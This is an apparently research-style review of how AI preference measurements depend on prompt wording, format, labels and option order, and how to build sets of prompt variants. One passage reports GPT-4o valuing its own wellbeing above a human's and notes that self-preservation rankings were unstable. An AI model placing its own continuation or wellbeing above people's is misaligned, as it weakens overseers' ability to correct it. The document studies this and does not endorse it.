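# Reporting measured AI preferences as distributions over prompt wordings and formats

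## What a measured preference is and how the prompt enters it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation. Researchers and AI developers ask such models questions about taste, politics and morality, and publish the tallied answers as the models' preferences or values. A measured preference is what a model's answers to a set of prompts indicate it would choose. The term implies nothing about inner states. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use "preference" in this sense, to mean only that an observer can explain the model's behaviour as if it came from an ordering of the options.

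Measuring a model's preference requires a prompt. The same question can be worded and formatted in many ways, and the model may answer differently depending on the version. When it does, the published figure depends partly on the prompt writer's choices, which readers never see.

### From one question to a published figure

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure that several later studies have adopted. They present the model with two outcomes, labelled Option A and Option B, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and tell it to reply with only "A" or "B". The main experiments use 500 outcomes, each described in a short sentence, ranging from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid impact. One comparison is between $3,000 and a car.

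A single reply to that prompt is weak evidence of a preference, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. At 0 the model always takes the most probable next piece of text, and at 1 it draws in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. Mazeika and colleagues mostly worked at temperature 1 and sent each prompt ten times. They also swapped the two outcomes, so that the car was option A, and pooled the answers from both orders. An option's choice share is the fraction of repeated answers in which the model picks it. If a model takes the money in 14 of 20 answers, the choice share of the money is 70%.

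When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered "A" in both orders. The money therefore had a choice share of 100% when it was listed first and 0% when it was listed second, which averages to 50%. Mazeika and colleagues read this as indifference, and they have some evidence for it. When they raised the sum to $10,000, the model took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both. But the model would also give the same answers at $3,000 if it slightly preferred the car and had a stronger tendency to answer "A". Either way, a researcher who had asked only with the money listed first would have reported that GPT-4o always prefers $3,000 to a car.

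A choice share covers one pair, and 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues therefore query a selection, favouring pairs that look close and outcomes with few comparisons so far, and fit a statistical model to the results. It descends from Thurstone's law of comparative judgment of 1927, which *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) names as the foundation of the approach, alongside the related Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Each option gets a utility, a number for how strongly the chooser favours it. The utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with a noise variance σ². The chance of choosing A over B is then

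P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ converts a distance along the bell curve into a probability, so that Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. Take means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each. The combined noise is 1, and the formula predicts that the model will pick A in 84% of answers. With variances of 2 each the combined noise doubles and the prediction falls to 69%.

A fitting program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce all the observed choice shares at once. Only differences between means enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) set it by giving the outcome "no change" a utility of 0. Researchers usually check the fit on comparisons they left out of the fitting. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 fitted rankings predicted more than 85% of such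 choices. But if the left-out comparisons use the same prompt as the rest, a high score shows only that the answers to that prompt are consistent with each other, not what another prompt would have produced.

Some published figures require a further calculation. For quantities such as lives saved, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve to the utility of N units of each good, utility = a·ln(N) + b, and then calculate how many units of one good match one unit of another. When both goods have the same slope a, this exchange rate is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). Because of the exponential, a modest shift in utility multiplies the exchange rate. With a = 0.5, moving one curve up by 0.5 changes the rate by a factor of 2.7, whether the shift comes from the model or from the prompt.

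The formula also assumes that the answers reflect a single ordering plus noise. Chawla and colleagues tested this on seven models with public parameters, using jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. They posed every pair in four wordings and both orders, with random labels. Under any formula of this family, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two shares. The models' answers broke this rule by more than noise allows in nearly every case, and still did so when the test held wording and order fixed. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers mix several orderings. Their fit settled on one ordering in some cases, such as Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, so a mixture probably cannot account for every violation. They also point out that a user receives one sampled answer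 and never sees the average, so a choice share of 60% means that four users in ten get the other option.

### Questionnaires and free text

The procedure above is a forced choice. According to Trhlik and colleagues, it came into use after researchers found that models' results on political tests and personality inventories written for people shifted with the language, the question order and the permitted answers. Choosing between two options requires no shared rating scale, and researchers can easily swap the options. However, the model has no way to decline. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore adds two answers, one for equal preference and one for "depends". Adding answers does not always lead models to express indecision. ETV Bharat's *Who Gets The Kidney?* (2026) reports a Penn State study in which chatbots chose between two patients for one kidney, in some runs with the option of flipping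 a coin. The chatbots almost never expressed indecision, although people often do in such cases.

Questionnaires and rating scales remain common. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) takes 206 questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important family is in one's life, and puts them to a range of models with graded answers to choose from. The paper compares several ways of scoring the responses. A researcher with access to the model's internal probabilities can read off the probability of each answer letter, or score each complete answer text. Without that access, the researcher samples written responses, extracts the chosen option from each, and divides the number of times an option appears by the number of samples, which gives the choice share again. Counting can miss rare answers. Shen and colleagues calculate that an option with a probability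 of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at temperature 0.7.

A third approach lets the model write or converse freely and has a judge, usually another language model, decide what position the text takes. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user in an open conversation with the model under test. Two independent runs of the same set-up gave the same verdict 79.1% of the time. When a different model played the user, agreement averaged about 73%, and different judges agreed in 78 to 90% of cases. The choice of judge can have a much larger effect. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed judges' ratings on a safety benchmark and attributed 43.8% of the variance to the choice of judge and under 0.5% to prompt wording by itself.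 Those were safety ratings, not preferences, but studies that use a judge to score preferences in free text also need to account for the judge's effect.

### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

Sampling variation is the difference between repeated answers to exactly the same prompt, and prompt variation is the difference in choice share between prompts that ask the same question. Repeating a prompt more times reduces the uncertainty from sampling but not the uncertainty from the choice of prompt.

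Suppose a researcher sends the money-or-car prompt a thousand times and the model takes the money 700 times. The usual 95% confidence interval, which accounts for random variation between repeats, runs from about 67% to 73%. Ten thousand repeats with the same share would narrow it to about 69% to 71%. Both intervals estimate only the long-run share for that one prompt. If the model takes the money 55% of the time under another wording, that value lies far outside both intervals, and no number of repeats of the original prompt could have revealed it.

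Messing shows by simulation that an interval that ignores the choice of prompt and judge contains the true value less often as the number of test items grows. The interval narrows with more items, but the error from those choices stays the same size.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not help either. *Mind the Gap* uses this setting and describes the resulting rankings as highly stable across identical runs, reflecting the model's real propensities and not generation noise. The rankings are stable because the model always takes the most probable continuation. A model that gives the money option a 51% probability therefore looks the same as one that gives it 99%. Rewording the prompt can also still change the answer, which *Mind the Gap* guards against by asking in five templates.

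The opposite mistake is to try many prompts but sample each only once. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that such designs attribute differences to the prompts that are partly due to chance. Suppose twenty wordings, each asked once, produce twelve choices of the money and eight of the car. The model may choose the money about 60% of the time under every wording, or it may always choose the money under twelve wordings and always choose the car under the other eight. Telling these cases apart requires asking each wording repeatedly.

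In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two names, two numbers or two fictional cities. They used 50 versions of "which do you prefer?" and applied each to 200 pairs in both orders. For most models, the results varied more between prompts than they would by chance alone. The choice of questions also adds variation. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports intervals that account for its selection of 225 short scenarios and states that they do not account for prompt wording.

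### What can change while the question stays the same

A wording is one phrasing of a question, and two wordings are paraphrases if they ask the same thing. Format means the layout features that don't change what the question asks, such as labels, separators, capitalization and the order of the options.

| What changes | One version | Another version | Example in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Which of these two names do you prefer?" | "Which name, from the pair, gets your vote?" | Blumer and colleagues |
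| Separators and capitals | Standard punctuation and spacing | Altered punctuation, spacing or capitals | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Labels | A and B | Red and Blue, or 1 and 2 | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Option order | Money first | Car first | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Start of the reply | Left blank | Already filled in with "Certainly! I would select option" | Shen and colleagues |
| Answer scale | Two options | Two options plus "equal" and "depends" | *Mind the Gap* |

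Whether a changed prompt still asks the same question is sometimes a matter of judgment. One of the paraphrases that a language model wrote for Blumer and colleagues asks which item "would you put first". Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly answered with the name that comes first in the alphabet, which is a sensible answer to a question about ordering rather than preference. Changing the answer scale is also a doubtful case, because a model that may answer "depends" has a different task from one that may not. Messing averages only over prompts that share a task, answer format and scoring, and would treat a change of answer format as a separate factor. That seems safer for preferences too.

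### What the figure describes

A preference measured with a single prompt depends on both the model and the prompt. For example, "GPT-4o picks $3,000 over a car when the money is listed first as Option A" is accurate, but "GPT-4o prefers $3,000 to a car" omits the conditions under which the model made that choice.

This caution arguably matters less for a model's overall ranking of outcomes than for its preferences within particular pairs. Mazeika and colleagues re-ran their measurements in seven languages and with altered syntax, phrasing and labels, and found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across the versions. This is evidence that the answers aren't arbitrary, but a correlation across a whole list of outcomes can stay high while preferences within some pairs reverse, and public claims usually concern particular pairs. *The Ethics Engine* (2025) also defends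 the idea of an underlying tendency, arguing that ten phrasings may bring ten different answers, yet their mean and variance reveal where the model tends to settle. That argument supports asking in ten ways and publishing both numbers. Trhlik and colleagues go further and call reported preferences "context-conditioned measurements". They regard even the bare question, with no task around it, as one framing among others and not a neutral baseline.

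People cite these figures as evidence about political and regional bias. Mazeika and colleagues measured utilities for 150 US policy proposals and concluded that most current models cluster together politically, in line with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) announced that ChatGPT "systematically favours wealthier, Western regions", based on 20.3 million queries. Readers can't tell from that total how many ways the researchers asked each question.

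Figures on the worth of lives are the most widely repeated. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and a blog post, *Governments must stop AI Bias*, calls for state intervention because of those exchange rates. A Russian-language news item from October 2025, OBOZ.UA's *Как ШИ оценивает человеческие жизни*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 values white lives at one eighteenth of South Asian ones. Some coverage also gets details wrong. RBC-Ukraine's *Запобігти ядерній катастрофі* reports that GPT agreed to sacrifice a woman to prevent a nuclear catastrophe, but the researcher's post, which the article reproduces, lists GPT's rating as "strongly disagree".

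Other figures concern a model's preferences about itself. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and called the model selfish. Trhlik and colleagues note that the strongest safety conclusions from pairwise studies rest on preferences about human life and self-preservation, and that rankings in both areas were among the least stable when they changed the task around the question.

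## How far answers about values move with wording, format and option order

Published results differ on how much a model's answers about values depend on the prompt. In some tests a trivial edit reverses a moral decision, while in others five rewordings leave a profile of values almost unchanged. Much of this difference comes from what the researchers changed. Rewording a question without changing its options has usually had modest effects on averaged results, but relabeling or reordering the options has often had large effects.

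### Rewording the question

In an early study, Röttger and colleagues (2024) examined the Political Compass Test, a political questionnaire with fixed answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) credits them with showing that a model may answer differently when a direct question ("Do you support X?") becomes a hypothetical one about how to handle X. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the same study for the finding that small changes in phrasing can move answers by more than the differences between preferences. The models in that study are now more than two years old. The direct question also asks for an opinion while the hypothetical one asks for a course of action, so a model could answer them differently without contradicting itself.

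Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, kept closer to true paraphrases. They asked five models 200 opinion questions, each with five human-validated paraphrases, under deterministic settings. The models had to reply Yes, No or Neither. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most stable answers, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to surface changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered consistently but differed more often from the other models. They conclude that robustness depends more on alignment strategies and reasoning design than on size alone, but the evidence is only suggestive because the five models differ in all these respects at once.

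Wording had less effect on answers in a study of everyday tasks. Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, had six models complete 30 tasks a hundred times each. In one task, the model buys a fruit basket, either from a farmers' market for $50 or from a chain store for $45. To check the effect of wording, they paraphrased the prompts for two of the 30 tasks in three further ways. Most outcomes did not change, and the occasional changes came from GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Because the check covered only two tasks, it is weak evidence about the other 28.

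The strongest figures for stability come from *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which measured ten models in two ways. The first was a standard questionnaire in which the model rates how well each of 40 short portraits of a person fits it. The second was a set of 15,000 multiple-choice questions built from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. In one request, a separated parent objects because the other parent is about to introduce their three-year-old to a new partner. Each question offers four actions, each expressing a different value from a list of ten, such as security or benevolence. Five language models each revised the prompts, producing five versions of each task.

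Huang, Qin and colleagues report a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the scenario decisions. If a value accounts for an average of 10% of a model's choices, a coefficient of 2.5% means that its share in any one version typically differs from that average by a quarter of a percentage point.

The questionnaire has an average of four portraits per value, while each value is on offer in about 6,000 of the 15,000 scenario questions, enough for individual reversals in opposite directions to mostly cancel out. These two percentages therefore do not show that a single scenario decision is nearly four times as steady as a single rating. Some of the 9.3% also probably comes from asking a different question, because the questionnaire versions differ in more than style. One asks how closely the statements match the model's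 own "personality", another asks about its reasoning patterns and decision-making tendencies, and a third tells it to respond as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state. The rating scale changes too, with a score of 4 labelled "Somewhat like me" in one version and "Moderately aligned with my approach" in another.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues used far more paraphrases in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026). Their test framework, PERSIST, gives open models two personality questionnaires, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, with answers from 1 to 5. The researchers wrote 100 paraphrases of each item with a language model's help and compared the effects of rewording and reordering the items. Rewording produced significantly more variation than reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters,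 but not in the nineteen smaller ones. This may be because the small models already varied so much with question order that rewording could add little, but four large models are too few to settle it.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, a study of consumer choices, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) claim that the model matters more than the prompt. They asked models to play a traveller and write out a probability for each of 300 airports as a destination. Across five paraphrases of the prompt, their summary measures had an average coefficient of variation of 10.5%. They compared distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. It ranged from 0.36 to 0.50 between Llama models of different sizes, and from 0.13 to 0.33 when the prompt changed.

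However, those prompt changes altered the traveller's age or education, or the departure airport, so they changed the question itself and not just its wording. The five paraphrases appear only in the other statistic, which is on a different scale. One could argue that the conclusion holds comfortably because a paraphrase should matter less than a new traveller. This argument seems plausible for models far apart in size, but the gap between the two larger Llama models was not clearly bigger than the largest prompt effects, and for the Qwen and Mistral families the divergences between sizes were only 0.14 to 0.28. The choices were also about flights, restaurants and kitchen goods, not moral or political values.

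### Changing labels and answer formats

Oh and Demberg re-examined a study in which Takemoto gave language models the dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the model must say which of two outcomes is better, "Case 1" or "Case 2". The answers yield preferences on nine dimensions, such as sparing the young over the old or pedestrians over passengers. Oh and Demberg repeated the procedure with 50,000 scenarios on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and obtained virtually identical results. When they then replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model's decisions changed, often to the opposite. Keeping the original labels but swapping the scenarios they referred to also made a notable difference.

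Oh and Demberg also found that the scenarios split the attributes being compared unevenly between the two labels. For example, if saving the elderly were Case 1 in 60% of the scenarios that pit old against young, a model that always answered "Case 1" would appear to favour the elderly in 60% of its decisions. When Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several dimensions and seemed to decide at random. The earlier result had been reproducible because every repetition had the same imbalance.

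Labels can also distort a comparison between two versions of a model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently. They varied the share of training examples with the first group's answers from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Of the questions on which a model gives either group's majority answer, their agreement score is the share on which it gives the first group's. The gap between the lowest and highest scores across the mixtures shows how strongly training moved the model.

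Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement with four other prompts. Two changed only the framing, by asking which statement is closer to the model's own view or by adding that there is no right answer. These altered the distance, which can be at most 1, by no more than 0.15. A third prompt labelled the options with letters instead of numbers. This reduced the distance by 0.04 to 0.19 after the simplest kind of training, in which the model imitates example answers, and by 0.31 to 0.60 after three longer training sequences. The training examples had used numbers, so part of what the models learned apparently depended on numeric labels.

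Answer formats have comparable effects. Khan and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered on four-point scales. The models replied with the number of their answer in one condition and with its text in the other. With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and changing the format often moved a model's average by more than that. A shift of 0.114 is equivalent to moving one step on the four-point scale on about a third of the questions, all in the same direction. The reply format alone could therefore change which country a model is reported to resemble most.

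Khan and colleagues also tested Mazeika and colleagues' forced-choice finding that GPT-4o values lives differently by country. They paired the same 11 countries in every combination and in both orders, and asked GPT-4o to rate its preference on one of two scales. On the four-point scale, which required it to favor one side, GPT-4o's ratings gave the countries unequal scores. The five-point scale added "No preference" in the middle, and GPT-4o chose it in 100% of the comparisons, so every country scored exactly 0.50.

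Khan and colleagues think this suggests that the forced choice largely produces the country ranking. Their data also fit another explanation, that the model has learned to decline such comparisons when it can and leans one way when it cannot. Their study is not an exact replication, because they averaged ratings and did not recompute the exchange rates. The chatbots in the Penn State kidney study hardly ever chose the neutral option, so offering one does not always have this effect. A published claim that "GPT-4o values lives unequally" needs the addition "when it has to choose".

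### Changing the order

In the same survey experiment, Khan and colleagues reversed the answer scale, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important". They did not change the wording of the question or the options. All five models' answers changed significantly across the two presentation tests, and the shifts again often exceeded the spread between countries.

The everyday-task study tested both rewording and option order on the same six models, so their effects can be compared directly. Three paraphrases changed little, but three reorderings of the options led all six models to choose substantially different options. Arunasalam and colleagues call their multiple-choice tasks "highly brittle to option ordering", yet their main results for those tasks come from a single order. One such result is that every model always paid more for a battery from a shop that does not sell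 customers' data, while 70% of people did. They report that no order they tried brought the models close to human choices. The claim that models and people differ therefore held under every order tried, but the exact shares depend on the order.

Liu and colleagues' fifth prompt reversed the order of the answer options but still numbered them upward from 1. In most cases, this reversed the measured effect of training, so that models trained on more of the first group's opinions gave answers that agreed with that group less.

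Their other results suggest how this happens. On the religion questions used in training, the first group's majority answer had a higher number than the second group's in 67% of cases. A model can therefore match the first group fairly often by learning to prefer high numbers, without learning anything about religion. When the options are reversed, the same habit leads it to the second group's answers. Liu and colleagues also saw signs of such habits outside the survey. In a test of everyday reasoning with two numbered options, "1" was correct for 51% of the questions, but the trained models chose it for between 13% and 95% of them. The paper's main text lists the prompt check among the tests that its central finding passed. The finding did hold for the reworded prompts, but the result for the reversed order appears only in the appendix.

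Liu and colleagues also gave the five prompts to three ordinary chat models of similar size that had not had the opinion training. For each prompt, they counted how often the model's choice differed in content from its choice under each of the other four, and averaged the results.

| Prompt | Average disagreement with the other four prompts (range over three models) |
|---|---|
| Reference, with numbered options | 36.2–38.8% |
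| Asks for the model's own view | 28.7–38.0% |
| States that there is no right answer | 28.0–40.5% |
| Letters instead of numbers | 34.0–44.8% |
| Options in reverse order | 47.2–51.0% |

Every row except the last includes one comparison with the reversed prompt, which inflates the row's average disagreement. Reversal changed the most answers. Without those comparisons, these small models' answers still differed between two prompts in the original order on an average of 26 to 35% of the questions.

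People's answers are not perfectly stable either. Huang, Qin and colleagues gave human participants five scenarios twice in one session, reordering the options the second time. The answers matched in 69.4% of cases. Some mismatches will have come from second thoughts rather than the new order, but the figure still shows that perfect agreement is too strict a standard for questions on which people may also hesitate.

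The order of the questions matters too. Tosato and colleagues shuffled the items of their questionnaires 250 times and asked them one after another in the same conversation, so each new order also gave the model a different history of earlier questions and answers. At temperature 0, even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answers 4 in nine runs and 5 in a tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. This much variation is tolerable for one item, but a researcher who runs the questionnaire once cannot know which of the 250 results their result resembles.

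Option order seems to matter less in long lists. When Huang, Kim and colleagues shuffled their list of 300 airports 15 times, the average coefficient of variation was 9.6%, slightly below the figure for paraphrases. Chicago O'Hare was among the top five destinations every time. The models distributed probabilities over the whole list instead of naming one option, which may explain part of the difference from the studies with two to five options.

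### Why some studies find stability and others do not

Comparisons of whole rankings usually show more stability than comparisons of single answers. The order of two outcomes can therefore still reverse between prompts, despite the strong correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found. For example, if the utilities of many outcomes have a standard deviation of 2, and each new wording adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every utility, two wordings produce lists with a correlation of about 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. But if two outcomes have true utilities 0.2 apart, the fitted utilities put them in the wrong order under roughly one wording in three.

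The translation check in *Knowing But Not Doing* has the same limit. Scores from the English and Chinese questionnaires correlated at 0.954 or higher for every model, but each correlation covers only ten values, and the models rate some of them far above others.

How close the options are in utility matters just as much. In the formula from the previous section, a pull toward the label "A" acts like extra utility for whichever option carries it. Suppose the combined noise is 1 and the pull is 0.5. If the options' utilities differ by 2, the model picks the better one in 99% of answers when it is option A and in 93% when it is option B. If they differ by only 0.2, the same pull changes those figures to 76% and 38%, so the preference appears to reverse.

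Oh and Demberg's results agree with this. In scenarios where no values conflict, the models answered with high accuracy under all the prompt variations. Moral dilemmas set important considerations against each other, so studies that use them are likely to find more reversals than studies with lopsided choices. Many pairs of outcomes in *Utility Engineering* differ so widely that a label can have little effect on the choice. High stability on such a list is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave on the contested pairs that attract attention.

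The type of task probably affects how much answers vary. Answers to the scenarios in *Knowing But Not Doing* varied less than answers to the questionnaire, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the scenario results were averaged over far more items. To test whether the personality items were unsuitable for machines, Tosato and colleagues rewrote them, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. The answers to individual items varied about as much as before.

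Format and wording also affect answers on indirect tasks. Khan and colleagues had models judge 600 pairs of cover letters, rewritten by GPT-4o to express opposite cultural values. Switching between four-, five- and six-point answer scales significantly changed the results on five of six cultural dimensions, though the shifts were small, from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking for reasons first, or casting the model as a career coach instead of a hiring manager, shifted the results on some dimensions several times as much.

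Larger models are more consistent on some tests. In Tosato and colleagues' study, variation between question orders fell significantly as size increased, and the paraphrases in the everyday tasks mostly affected older models. But large models can still be sensitive to option order. Llama 3.1 405B was among the models whose everyday choices changed with it, and among those that shifted in Khan and colleagues' survey. Liu and colleagues tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so their disagreement rates may well overstate the problem for larger systems. The newest models in any of these studies date from 2025, so new measurements are needed to tell whether systems released in 2026 are steadier.

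### Does rigid scoring create the sensitivity?

*Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity* (2025) argues instead that much of the measured sensitivity comes from rigid scoring of the answers. If a scoring program looks for "A" or "B" and the model writes "I would lean towards the second option", the program discards the reply or misreads it. When one wording produces more such replies than another, the measured share of choices changes even though the model's choices have not.

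Excluding unreadable replies can affect the results of preference studies. In Oh and Demberg's replication, 79.77% of the 50,000 replies clearly named a case, and the other 10,115 were left out of the analysis. Of the valid replies, 53% chose Case 1, but the true share could be anywhere from 42% to 63%, depending on what the missing replies would have said. Changing the labels could move the result within that range just by changing which replies were readable. Tosato and colleagues discard a whole run if a single reply is invalid, so their results describe only the runs in which the model kept to the format throughout.

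The objection is weaker for option order. When Liu and colleagues reversed the options, the model still replied with a single number, so the scorer had no synonyms to miss. The numbers now stood for different content, and the measured effect of training changed direction. Missing replies could cause this only if the model stopped answering the particular questions that would reverse the effect. A habit of choosing certain numbers is a far more plausible explanation. The objection has the same weakness for Khan and colleagues' reversed scales.

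The better test is to let the model answer freely, and here the evidence is mixed. Several of the everyday tasks have open answers, such as a list of ten Olympic swimmers or three recipes. Arunasalam and colleagues first asked for each swimmer's country and each recipe's dietary restrictions, to make the lists easier to score by program. When they dropped the request, the models favoured North American swimmers even more heavily, and the recipes covered more dietary restrictions. Scoring these lists involved no rigid matching of "A" or "B". The request itself had changed what the models wrote, so a more lenient scorer could not have undone the effect.

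Other evidence supports the objection. In the safety ratings that Messing analysed, prompt wording by itself mattered very little, but the choice of judge mattered far more. Using free text with a model as judge may therefore replace one source of variation with another. A judge can recognise a correct answer in any phrasing, but preferences are harder to judge because a hedged paragraph may not amount to a choice at all.

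Rigid scoring is thus a likely cause of some differences between wordings, especially where many replies are unreadable, but a poor explanation for reversals under a new option order. Researchers who keep the replies can measure how much scoring contributes by scoring them with both the strict program and a lenient reader, then comparing how far the choice share moves between prompts under each. Any movement that disappears under the lenient reader came from the scoring. People without access to the replies can still use the proportion that were unreadable under each prompt. If it is near zero for every prompt, discarded replies cannot account for much, but if it changes sharply between prompts, the difference in choice share is suspect.

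## Choosing the set of prompts

Before measuring how much a preference varies across prompts, a researcher has to decide which prompts count as versions of the same question. Too narrow a set hides variation that readers should know about, while too broad a set mixes in different questions and makes the model look unstable when it sensibly answers them differently. Later calculations cannot correct either mistake, because they start from the chosen set.

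### Which prompts ask the same question

For factual questions, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, count a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. Preference questions have no correct answer. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) offers a definition that works without one, in which the reworded prompt must keep the same intent, constraints and meaning, without adding or removing requirements. But for value questions, it is in doubt whether two wordings have the same meaning.

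A more useful test is whether a person with settled views would answer both versions the same way. The views have to be settled because undecided people may change their answer even to an identical question. A reviewer can apply the test by trying to imagine someone who would answer the two versions differently without having changed their mind. If such a person is easy to imagine, the versions are different questions.

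"Which do you prefer?", "Which is better?" and "Which would help most?" are different questions, so a researcher who pooled the answers might find a large spread and wrongly attribute it to the model's sensitivity to wording. Suppose a city can build either a concert hall or a flood wall. A music lover who lives on a hill may prefer the hall but think the wall is better for the city. A council member may believe that the wall would help more people but that building the hall is better, because the city promised it to a donor.

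The table applies the test to some paraphrases of "Which of these two outcomes do you prefer?"

| Candidate | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Of these two outcomes, which do you prefer?" | Same | Only the word order changes |
| "Which of these two outcomes is better?" | Different | People can prefer what they judge to be worse |
| "Which of these two outcomes would help most?" | Different | Usefulness is only one reason to prefer something |
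| "Which of these two outcomes would you put first?" | Different | It can refer to order in a list |
| "Which of these two outcomes would you choose?" | Borderline | Choosing can imply responsibility for the result |

The last candidate works as an equivalent wording when the options are a kayak and a car, but it may not when someone dies in both outcomes, because a person may hope for one outcome and still refuse to bring it about. Equivalence can depend on the options as well as the wording, so reviewers should read each candidate with several real pairs of options filled in.

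Loaded terms are harder to classify and are best treated as borderline. "Estate tax" and "death tax" can refer to the same tax, and a person with settled views who knows this would give the same answer with either term. But opponents of the tax favour "death tax", so a model may treat that term as a hint about the answer the user wants. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* that models may use small changes in subjective questions as such cues.

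Researchers can also try the test on people, by giving some participants the same wording twice and others the two different wordings. People do not always match their own earlier answers, as the participants in *Knowing But Not Doing* showed, so the right baseline is how often answers match when the same wording is repeated, not 100%. If answers to the two different wordings match about as often, there is no sign that the wordings differ in meaning.

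Two reviewers should judge each candidate wording separately, and the record should contain the exact wording, each reviewer's verdict and the reason for it. A candidate on which they disagree counts as borderline. The researcher leaves borderline wordings out of the main set but still runs them, and publishes the result with and without them. If ten accepted wordings give an average choice share of 68% and adding four borderline ones lowers it to 66%, it hardly matters whether the borderline ones are included. If adding them lowers it to 52%, the researcher should tell readers that the measured preference depends on which wordings count as the same question.

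### A fixed list or a sample

A result from a fixed list of prompts applies only to those prompts. For example, finding that a model takes the money in 9 of 10 listed wordings does not show what it would do with an eleventh. However, the result requires no assumption about other wordings, and anyone with the list can repeat the measurement. *Mind the Gap* uses a fixed list of five templates.

To make a claim about new prompts, a researcher needs to define a population of prompts and sample from it at random. Ten wordings that someone happened to think of don't support such a claim, however varied they are, because they weren't drawn from a defined population. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses a written set of rules to define a usable population, the formats that a non-adversarial user might plausibly choose.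 The number of wordings to draw depends on the precision required, as the section on confidence intervals explains.

The choice of population affects the spread. Shen and colleagues left out typos and swapped words because they wanted well-formed questions, while Romanou and colleagues included typos because real users make them. In Romanou and colleagues' study, the most damaging word-level change, such as a typo or a stray space, lowered GPT-5's accuracy by an average of 9.3 points over six benchmarks. Extra characters around the prompt lowered it by only 0.8 points. Typos belong in the population if the claim is about how a model responds to everyday users, but a study of a carefully edited questionnaire has little reason to include them.

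Paraphrases written by a language model represent only how that model writes. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrases by GPT-4o changed most models' accuracy very little, although GPT-5 lost 5.7 points under the worst of them. Romanou and colleagues point out that machine rewriting may standardise the language and so make questions easier to answer. The spread of results across machine-written wordings may therefore understate the spread across wordings written by people.

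### Building the set

The first step is to write a seed question, a single plain wording that defines what the researcher wants to measure. It should make clear whose interests count and whether the model may decline to choose. If the seed doesn't specify whether "prefer" means "want for yourself" or "want for the world", its paraphrases will differ in which meaning they convey.

The researcher then lists the features to vary, such as wording, labels, separators, casing and option order, and those to hold constant. The answer scale, the language and any role given to the model should be held constant, because changing them may change the task.

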